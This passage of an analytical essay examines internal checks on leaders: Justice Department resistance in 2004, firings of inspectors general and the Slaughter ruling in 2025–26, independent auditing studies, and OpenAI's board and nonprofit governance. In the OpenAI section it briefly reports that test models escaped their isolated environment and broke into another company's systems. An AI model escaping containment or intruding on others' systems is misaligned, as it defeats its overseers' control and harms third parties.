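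The suspension lasted a few weeks. Justice Department lawyers resumed approving methods case by case that summer. In December 2004, Daniel Levin, OLC's acting head, issued a more moderate opinion on torture, but a footnote left the office's earlier conclusions about particular methods in place. Steven Bradbury, the next acting head, approved the methods in May 2005, individually and in combination. Bush nominated him to lead the office permanently a month later.

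Comey objected to the opinion on combined methods. In emails at the time, he described warning Gonzales, by then Attorney General, about how it would look when the public found out. The opinion went out anyway. Comey had already announced that he was leaving, so he could not threaten to resign. The CIA used some of the methods until November 2007.

### Why the White House gave way on surveillance

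Both programs needed the Justice Department's approval, but only the surveillance approval expired, so Comey could force a decision in March 2004 by not signing the renewal. Withholding his signature was not enough to stop the program, however, because Bush used a different lawyer's. An interrogation opinion stayed in effect until a senior official withdrew it, and when Goldsmith did so, the CIA could ask his successors for another.

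The objectors to surveillance were few but well placed. Only five Justice Department officials knew of the program by the end of 2003, including Attorney General Ashcroft and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Once Comey and Mueller joined the objectors, the leaders of the department and the FBI were nearly unanimous. On interrogation, the opponents were scattered among departments and often did not know what the others knew. Ashcroft had accepted the CIA's interrogation program, so an official who objected to it could not expect him to resign too.

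In the terms of the refusal game, the president needed Mueller for the NSA's surveillance program but not for the CIA's interrogation program. In 2002, after FBI agents complained about the treatment of Abu Zubaydah, Mueller kept the bureau out of the CIA's harsh interrogations. They continued because the CIA had its own officers and contractors. The NSA, however, passed its leads to FBI field offices for investigation, and without the FBI it would have had nobody comparable to follow them up inside the country.

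### Did the officials win by themselves?

There is a good case that internal checks worked here without outside pressure. No court had ordered Bush to change the program, and no newspaper had yet reported it. Members of Congress who knew about it were not pressing him either. Hayden told the Offices of the Inspectors General that in all his briefings to members, nobody ever suggested that the NSA should stop. Losing the help of the FBI, or of the Justice Department lawyers who prepared the government's applications to the surveillance court, would have damaged the program from within, even if the public had never heard why.

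But a mass resignation would almost certainly have become public. It was an election year, and nominees to replace those who left would have faced Senate hearings. Goldsmith recalled that people in the department feared resignations would "spark a panic" and expose the program. Comey told Bush that Americans would "freak" when they learned what the NSA was collecting. Bush replied, "That's for me to worry about."

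Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the surveillance court's presiding judge, also learned on March 14 that the new authorization lacked the Attorney General's certification. According to an OLC memo, she intended to exclude anything derived from the program from applications to her court, which would have "virtually crippled" the government's counterterrorism applications. Bush changed his mind three days later, though there is no evidence that he knew of her reaction.

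The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the prospect of resignations appeared to be a significant factor in Bush's decision. Gonzales denied that it was the reason and cited executive privilege for not explaining further. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that he had thought of October 1973, when Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned over Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Bush did not want to repeat that crisis or have the press coverage that followed expose his programs.

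Judging by Bush's own account, the threat of a backlash from Congress and the press probably decided the matter. He had already replaced the missing signature, and the NSA was still following his orders. If he had had no reason to fear that backlash, he could probably have accepted the resignations, appointed acting officials and ordered the FBI back into the program within weeks. He would have lost some time and experienced people, but he believed the program was saving lives. Congress and the press could not have created this pressure alone, because almost no one in either knew about the program. The officials threatening to resign made exposure an immediate danger because they were so prominent that their departure would have required an explanation.

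### What disclosure and lawsuits added

The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception of calls and emails in December 2005. In February 2006, Gonzales assured senators that there had been no serious disagreement about the program the president had confirmed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Another controversy for Alberto Gonzales* recalled this careful wording after Comey's testimony in 2007. The government had begun conducting the interception under court orders early that year. Disclosure probably hastened the change, but the White House said it had worked on the change for two years, which would mean the work began before the *Times* article.

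Disclosure did not reduce the surveillance much at first. Congress debated the subject in public and in 2008 passed a law giving the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush's authorizations had. People who sued usually lost because they could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave plaintiffs that proof by leaking a court order for the bulk collection of phone records, which the objectors of 2004 had allowed to continue. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what the statute allowed, and within a month Congress voted to end it.

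The public learned more about what was behind the 2004 dispute only in 2015, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the *Times*. History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* describes newly released passages showing that Bush had tried to authorize parts of the program retroactively. The Justice Department had found a gap between what he had authorized and what the NSA was collecting.

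The press, Congress and the Supreme Court did more to restrain interrogation than anyone inside the executive branch had. After the Abu Ghraib photographs and newspaper reports on the secret prisons, Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in December 2005. In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda captives, so interrogators who violated it risked prosecution for war crimes. Bush acknowledged the CIA prisons that September and moved the 14 remaining prisoners to Guantánamo. But Congress soon narrowed the war crimes law, and the CIA resumed the program with a shorter list of methods.

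The interrogation program ended only after a presidential election. Barack Obama banned its methods in January 2009, two days after taking office, and his Justice Department withdrew the opinions that had approved them. A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union led to the release of those opinions in April and of most of Helgerson's report in August. The department declined to prosecute officers who had followed the opinions in good faith, so the opinions still protected them after the government had rejected the reasoning.

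## United States federal watchdogs and civil servants in 2025 and 2026

Fear of Congress and the press had probably influenced President Bush in March 2004. President Trump had less to fear from Congress when his second term began in January 2025, because his party controlled both chambers. He also claimed a constitutional power to dismiss officials whom Congress had protected, and the Supreme Court later accepted much of that claim. The period therefore tests what internal checks can do when their outside support weakens, though imperfectly, because another president might have left the same weakened checks alone.

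### Seventeen dismissals and a lawsuit

On the fifth day of his term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote to him to point this out, according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*

Eight of the 17 dismissed inspectors general sued. Judge Ana Reyes refused their request for emergency relief on February 14, 2025, the day they made it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Storch v. Hegseth*, she worried at a March hearing that reinstatement would achieve little because the president could immediately put them on leave and then remove them again.

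In September 2025, Judge Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing the inspectors general, but she declined to reinstate them, Government Executive (2025) reported. Reinstatement required them to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her view that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. The Senate had also confirmed successors to some of them by then, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. Law&Crime reported that Reyes postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case.

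Her ruling returned none of the eight to office. They were legally entitled to little more than a month's notice, so a judge could have restored only about a month of work. Congress and the newspapers knew of the override immediately, and a judge declared it unlawful, but the outside penalty was still close to zero because the sanction was so small. Even back pay would come from the Treasury and cost the president nothing.

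In June 2025 René Rocque, the acting inspector general of the Department of Education, told Congress that officials had met her requests for documents, staff and information with "unreasonable denials and repeated delays". Trump replaced her less than two weeks later, and Just Security quotes his explanation that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities". The timing suggests retaliation. Taking her complaint to Congress, as the law intends, did not protect her from removal.

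### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The case Reyes was waiting for concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had given the FTC's five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of any of these. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

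On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will those who exercise it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters answered that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the decision unsettles more than a century of law and practice.

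The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026) reports that more than two dozen independent agencies have similar rules. The Court ruled only on the FTC, but most of the other agencies' rules are unlikely to survive if a president ignores them.

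The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, five justices refused to let Trump remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, while her case continued. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. The justices relied on a tradition of independent monetary policy dating back to the country's first national banks. Cook may still lose her post if the government can show good cause. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), points out that the Court also barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. Congress therefore can't protect a watchdog by placing it inside the central bank.

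The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still constrain agencies through their procedures, for example by requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts. A president who removed too many members would then disable the commission. That might deter him if he wants the commission to issue rules, but it would encourage him to empty a body that hears complaints against his administration, because he gains when it cannot act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, had too few members to decide cases from 2017 to 2022, and appeals piled up.

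In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the president could also fire members of that board at will, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reported. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the dismissed member's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

Courts still enforce some limits on removal. Congress gave a separate advisory board the final say over hiring and firing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. The leaders of its parent agency tried to fire the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. On November 10, 2026, an appeals court upheld an order forbidding this. Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, found that requiring the board's approval was consistent with the president's constitutional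 powers. Abramowitz did better than the inspectors general partly because his statute requires another body to agree. A judge can enforce that requirement for as long as the board withholds approval, while a duty to give notice runs out after 30 days.

### A dismissed employee's route

Congress has restricted the dismissal of career civil servants since 1912, when it allowed removal only for reasons that would "promote the efficiency of" the service. *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026) describes the procedure that Congress added in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. Before dismissing an employee, the department must give her written notice and let her respond. If she is dismissed, she can appeal to an administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, then to the board's members. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reviews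 most of the board's decisions.

A federal employee who thinks her department is punishing her for reporting wrongdoing can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such reprisals and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to halt a dismissal during the investigation. In February 2025 the office's head, Hampton Dellinger, told the board that the firings of several probationary workers might be unlawful, and the board halted them.

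Trump had already tried to fire Dellinger, whose post also had tenure protection. On March 1 a judge ruled the firing illegal, and Fortune (2025) quoted Dellinger's promise to keep protecting federal employees, "and whistleblowers in particular". A few days later an appeals court let the removal take effect, and he dropped his case.

The process of appealing to the board failed in the case of Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two assistant chief immigration judges. Immigration judges decide deportation cases but work for the Justice Department, not the federal courts. The department fired both in February 2025 without notice or reasons. Ricketts (2026) writes in *Quick Take* that the evidence shows the department had mistaken them for probationary employees. Ricketts writes for Justice Connection, a group that supports Justice Department staff and has filed briefs on the judges' side.

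An administrative judge ordered the department to take them back. The department argued that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, allowed the Attorney General to dismiss them regardless of civil service law. In March 2026 the full Merit Systems Protection Board agreed. It classed the two as "inferior officers", meaning officials with significant authority who work under more senior ones. It held that dismissing them under Article II overrode their statutory protection and "thus deprives the Board of jurisdiction".

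If that ruling stands, a department can end an inferior officer's appeal by citing Article II. Candela, a former Justice Department lawyer whose own appeal is pending, argues that such employees would be worse off than most private workers. A private employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, but not because of their race or because they complained about safety. If the board will not hear an inferior officer's appeal, the officer may have nowhere to challenge a dismissal made for those reasons.

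The ruling removes protection from dismissal for officials who decide cases or make policy, who are often the ones whose refusal could stop an action. It does not cover a payroll clerk, who has no significant authority. In the ten-person example, the leader could dismiss the staff he most needs to carry out the order, while the others kept their protection.

| Step | How it normally works | Position in early December 2026 |
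|---|---|---|
| Notice and reply | The department gives reasons and hears the employee's answer | Justice skipped this step for the two immigration judges |
| Office of Special Counsel | It investigates reprisals and asks the board to halt dismissals | Trump removed its head in 2025 despite his tenure protection |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | It hears the appeal and can order reinstatement | It turns away inferior officers whom a department fires under Article II, and the president can fire its members |
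| Federal Circuit | It reviews the board's decisions | All its active judges are due to hear the immigration judges' appeal |
| Federal district court | It usually sends such complaints to the board | Some judges have let cases go ahead |

District courts normally send employees to the board because Congress meant the 1978 law to handle these disputes. A federal appeals court made an exception in a case about limits on immigration judges' public speaking. In the government's petition, *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. They described it as letting employees sue directly if the facts showed that the statutory system was no longer working as Congress intended. In November the judges' association returned to the Supreme Court, arguing that the justices' earlier decision in the case had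 left courts in different regions divided (Wagner, 2026, *‘Gagged’ immigration judges return to Supreme Court, asserting ‘First Amendment black hole’*).

Other dismissed employees have won early victories in district court. On October 26, 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had violated the separation of powers and Maurene Comey's right to due process when it fired her as a federal prosecutor. She is the daughter of James Comey, who refused to renew the surveillance program in 2004. Furman wrote that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). In early December, another judge let a different immigration judge's lawsuit proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

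The appeal by Jackler and Jaroch matters more than these rulings. In June the Federal Circuit agreed to have all its active judges hear the case without first sending it to the usual panel of three, although under its rules it will "almost never" do so. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the question is whether the civil service law's protections conflict with the president's removal powers under Article II. The two judges argue that the Constitution lets Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers, and the government argues that Article II overrides any such restriction. *Slaughter* did not settle this. In the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger noted that the opinion made no exception for civil service protections, though older precedents support them.

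The Federal Circuit has scheduled the argument for December 10, 2026. Justice Connection's *DOJ Employees Need a Clear Answer on the Constitutionality of Their Firings* says that the case could affect about two million federal employees and that the Justice Department has fired more than 100 immigration judges without due process. Ricketts worries that *Rogoff v. Trump*, a less favorable case moving quickly through another appeals court, could reach the Supreme Court first.

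Even if Jackler and Jaroch win, they will have spent nearly two years out of their jobs. Their former colleagues can see this. Anyone who is fired for refusing an improper order must now expect a longer and less certain fight to get the job back, and some employees will keep quiet for that reason, whatever the court decides.

### Which watchdogs stayed active

The inspectors general responded to the dismissals in different ways. Jack Goldsmith, the former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed their record in 2026 for Executive Functions, the newsletter he co-writes. By then Trump had removed about 20 inspectors general and the Senate had confirmed eight of his nominees, most with close ties to him or to the agency heads they would oversee. One of them, T. March Bell at the Department of Health and Human Services, described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President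 Trump" and the department's head.

The administration also restricted hiring and funding for the offices. Goldsmith cites a *Washington Post* report that the offices had fallen far behind on routine work and that career staff feared further cuts if they displeased the administration. A leader who wants less scrutiny may find such restrictions easier than firing people, because they require no letter to Congress and give nobody an obvious reason to sue.

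Goldsmith describes two proposed inquiries that did not go ahead. The Justice Department's watchdog office decided not to investigate claims that the FBI had fired people for political reasons, partly because of "limited resources". At the Defense Department, staff proposed to evaluate military targeting in strikes on boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. The new inspector general, Platte Moring, froze the proposal because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first and feared that the review would become too political.

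Other offices pressed on, including Defense itself before Moring arrived.

| Office and who ran it | What the office did | Support from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, under Stebbins (acting) | Finished its report on Hegseth's Signal messages | Both parties' leaders on the Armed Services Committee asked for it |
| Defense, under Moring (confirmed) | Froze the review of boat strikes | No apparent pressure from both parties |
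| Homeland Security, under Cuffari (confirmed in 2019) | Investigated Noem's advertising contracts and reported obstruction | A Democratic senator's request, later anger from both parties |
| Labor, under Anthony D'Esposito (confirmed in 2025) | Investigated allegations of misconduct by Chavez-DeRemer | None that Goldsmith mentions |
| Justice, under William Blier (career deputy) | Declined to investigate the FBI firings | None that Goldsmith mentions |

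Goldsmith thinks Congress makes much of the difference, through the nominees it confirms and the inquiries its leaders demand. The two Defense cases support this view. The same department under the same secretary allowed one sensitive investigation to finish but not the other, and only the first had clear backing from both parties. But the person in charge had also changed, and the review of military operations threatened the administration more than the report on a chat group did.

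The Labor case fits his explanation less well. D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, investigated a secretary who still seemed to have the president's favor, which Goldsmith calls a puzzle. Her resignation could mean that support for her was already weak or that the investigation had weakened it. Cuffari's persistence is also hard to predict from his record, since in 2024 a group of fellow inspectors general recommended that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct.

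The subject of the inquiry may explain more. All three inquiries that went ahead concerned a secretary's own conduct, such as her behavior at work or the award of a contract. The two that stopped concerned uses of power that the White House had reason to defend. A president can easily replace an embarrassing secretary and may even welcome a report that helps him do it, as Goldsmith suggests happened with Noem. He has far more to gain by stopping an inquiry into his own policies. On this view, the watchdogs could still check the secretaries to some extent but lost most of their power to check the president.

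Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right, particularly since Goldsmith chose them because they were striking. The two explanations also overlap, because members of the president's party will more readily support an inquiry into a secretary than one into a policy they voted for. A case in which an investigation of a major presidential policy went ahead with support from both parties would help to tell the two explanations apart, but his review contains none.

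### A rule the president mostly followed

In his first term, Trump fired inspectors general and replaced them with loyal officials. Congress responded in 2022 by limiting who can fill a vacancy. The inspector general's chief deputy, or "first assistant", takes over automatically. The president may choose someone else only if that person is already an inspector general or has been a senior employee of an inspector general's office for more than 90 days, and he must give Congress detailed reasons.

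As far as Goldsmith can tell, Trump followed this rule every time he bypassed a first assistant. Trump said in his letters that he was writing out of courtesy and did not accept that Congress could limit his power to remove officers, but he still chose from the permitted group and explained his choice. As a result, career officials or others who met the 2022 conditions were running most of the offices.

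This compliance is surprising because the same 2022 law required Trump to give detailed reasons for the 17 dismissals, and he did not. He may have obeyed the vacancy rule because it restricted him little. He could usually find someone acceptable among the many people who qualified, and when he wanted a closer ally, he could send a nominee to a friendly Senate. Obeying the notice rule would have kept 17 unwanted inspectors general in office for another month. The vacancy rule also works without a judge, since the deputy already works in the office and takes over unless the president acts.

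Goldsmith concludes that vacancies are now better for independence than confirmed appointments. He finds career officials who keep working quietly on small budgets preferable to dozens of confirmed loyalists. Senate confirmation can make a president hesitate to fire an official, but when senators approve whomever he nominates, it lets him replace a cautious acting official with an ally.

### Were the watchdogs accountable to anyone?

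Supporters of the dismissals see them as a gain for democracy. *The Constitution Vindicates Trump's Firing Of 17 Inspectors General*, published in The Federalist, argues that voters choose the president, and that officials he cannot remove "do not answer to voters". On this view, an inspector general may investigate whatever she likes, and her choices can damage a policy that the public voted for. The article adds that inspectors general performed poorly, missing, for example, the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records. The Court gave a similar reason in *Slaughter*, writing that subordinates stay accountable to the president, and he to the people, only if he can remove them.

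This argument has some merit. An official with secure tenure can pursue a grudge or a political cause, and the complaints against Cuffari show that watchdogs can misbehave. But inspectors general cannot order an agency to do anything, so an unaccountable one has much less power to abuse than an unaccountable regulator. Voters also need to know what a president's subordinates have done before they can judge him for it. The phone records example fits the article's argument poorly, because the White House had stopped the agency's own inspector general from reading the program's legal opinions, and more independence might have helped.

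Just Security proposes moving the inspectors general into the legislative branch, where they would answer to Congress. They would join the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be removed by the president. *Slaughter* may leave room for this, since the opinion distinguishes the power to bring lawsuits from investigating and informing, which may merely assist Congress in its own work. The inspectors general would probably have to give up their powers to arrest and search. They might also lose direct access to agency computer systems and have to request records. As outside enforcers, they would be much harder for a president to dismiss but would know less about what his departments were doing.

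## Internal checks in companies and at today's AI developers

Companies face a similar trade-off between independence and access with their auditors. An auditor paid by the company can see a great deal, but she is less independent because she knows the company will decide whether to hire her again.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when someone else makes that decision. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

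The trial covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of which made textiles. The researchers picked 233 of them at random, assigned each an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

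The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was usually less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them. These auditors reported that 93% of the factories they checked met the limit for particles in chimney gas, with 73% just below it. When the college staff repeated the measurements, 59% were over the limit.

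Across all pollutants, auditors hired by factories falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Assigned auditors did so about 80% less often. The estimates imply that hired auditors reported about a third as many violations as the rechecks found, and assigned auditors more than four-fifths as many. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations at the factories they were assigned to, so the improvement did not come from choosing firms that were more honest.

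The factories with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, although capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a factory emitted more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For a factory less than 50% over, it did so less than 10% of the time. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from their auditors' more honest reports, and they did not clean up. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the trial did not vary the penalties, and the dirtiest factories may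 also have had the cheapest improvements to make.

No factory owner had volunteered to give up the choice of auditor. The researchers and the regulator made the auditors independent, and the regulator also imposed the penalties. It could penalize the factories because they were small, with less than about $2 million of capital each. In the year before the trial, it had cut off power to about a tenth of them. A dominant firm might refuse an assigned auditor or be too important to shut down. The trial could not show what honest auditing achieves by itself, because Gujarat had no unregulated factories with honest auditors.

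### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which facilities followed through on their companies' promises to monitor themselves, since such promises are easy to make. Their data covered American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and these companies commit to keep looking for more.

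Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, and facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". In *Virtue or Else*, a magazine summary of the study, Ruvinsky emphasizes monitoring by regulators more than their threats. Short told the magazine that activists could provide "another set of eyeballs".

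The result on threats complicates the simple rule that a larger sanction always makes a leader more likely to give way. A company that promises to police itself because an official has just threatened it may only want the official to leave it alone. A company that volunteers is more likely to have managers who care whether self-policing works, and regular inspections may help those managers win arguments with their colleagues.

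A later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), found that companies which reported their own violations improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators took the reports as a sign of good faith and moved their enforcement efforts to other companies, which was a reasonable use of limited staff. But if self-policing works partly because regulators watch closely, a company with convincing internal checks could gradually lose the scrutiny that kept those checks effective.

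These studies compare companies under more and less scrutiny, and the companies chose whether to take part. All of them were still subject to inspectors or courts. The results suggest that leaders who want to obey the rules do better when somebody is watching, but they cannot show how those leaders would behave if nobody were able to watch them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Some AI developers have tried to create a check on the chief executive's power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not elect or remove its members.

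On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a report for other board members that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Another director, Helen Toner, later testified that the board was also concerned about "his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026).

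Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing, held a license to its technology and had committed $13 billion to the company. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports later trial testimony about the days after Altman's dismissal. Microsoft offered a job to everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds of employees said they would accept. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and he testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

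The employees had decisive leverage because OpenAI was worth little without the people who could train its models. Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave believable. In terms of the refusal game, the offer meant that employees would lose almost nothing if the protest failed, so even someone who doubted that others would join had reason to refuse. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion.

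Here the staff used joint refusal to defeat the internal check and bring the leader back. They may have had good reasons, but the case shows that insiders' power to withhold their work does not always help the people appointed to oversee the leader.

The board also weakened its own position by telling the public little beyond its complaint that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get directors to explain their reasons clearly and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published evidence and had a respected successor. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, doubts that better tactics are enough. He thinks the episode showed that even a socially minded board struggles against investors' desire for profit.

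A court could have done little for the directors, because an order upholding the dismissal could not have made 700 people work for the directors who had voted for it. The board's legal power was hardly in doubt, since a law firm that the new board hired concluded that the old board had acted within its authority.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI has legal ties to California and Delaware, where elected attorneys general oversee charities. Tallarita argued in 2024 that typically only such officials can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and that they are too busy and short of staff to do it well. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to enforce its mission himself by suing the company. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed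 its original purpose (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn unlimited profits but has a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change. In late October 2025 they let it proceed on conditions, which California set out in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

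Under these agreements, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs and publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Its leaders must also meet the attorneys general regularly.

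On paper, this committee has a blocking power that inspectors general lack. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay in releasing models, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said that nobody had pushed back. It is hard to judge how much this restrained the company without knowing how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. A company can easily tolerate a delay of a few days, so a harder test of the committee's power will be a delay when a rival is about to release something better.

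The restructuring also strengthened the investors' position. The foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Nadella admitted that Microsoft's stake is larger, Piedmont Exedra reports. The change removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, which its first agreements with OpenAI had excluded. If OpenAI became the sole developer of AGI, Microsoft, its largest outside investor, would therefore share in the gains from moving quickly.

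### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. Two months later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, published an assessment of whether OpenAI was meeting the conditions. Lawyers and advocates from two AI policy organizations signed it. They judged each of 20 conditions from public information.

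| Judgment | Conditions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | The company works to reduce risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The company gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board |

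The critics did not establish a clear breach of any condition, but they could confirm compliance with only five. They presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight others mainly because they had seen no sign to the contrary. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is not public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". The attorneys general may know much more from their private meetings, but reporters and voters cannot tell whether those officials are enforcing the agreement.

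The campaign's main complaint is that the committee may be too weak to use its powers. All its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that ensures safety. It is not publicly known whether the company told the committee about the problems that preceded the July incident. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

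Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company, so the nonprofit's board is unlikely to override the company's. By the critics' count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A majority could still meet a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only one who works for the company, and the agreements let the company's board decide what counts as independence.

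The dispute also concerns OpenAI's own safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, describes when the company will stop developing a dangerous model, including one that only employees use. In May 2026 the company published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. It mostly covers models that outsiders can use. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating the framework it publishes under the state's law. Not For Private Gain treats the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that exposes OpenAI to those fines, which casts doubt on the company's commitment to the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework.

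Metzger and Stack described a similar effect in federal agencies, which have a reason to keep internal rules vague if courts will enforce them. The fine is also too small to be much of an expense for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, though the public finding of wrongdoing could matter.

OpenAI acted on its framework when it found that a new model called Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. It paused some of the training and testing, and on August 18 it announced new safeguards and promised to update the framework. Critics say the framework required this update before a model reached that level, and that the company was therefore inventing its safeguards as it went along.

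The attorneys general have less leverage now than in October 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent to complete the restructuring. Today they have to discover a breach, prove it and persuade a judge to order a remedy, while the company keeps building on the new structure. Katyal's objection to checks that come after a president acts applies here too. OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner could restore some of that leverage, because the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its special shares.

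### Anthropic's trust

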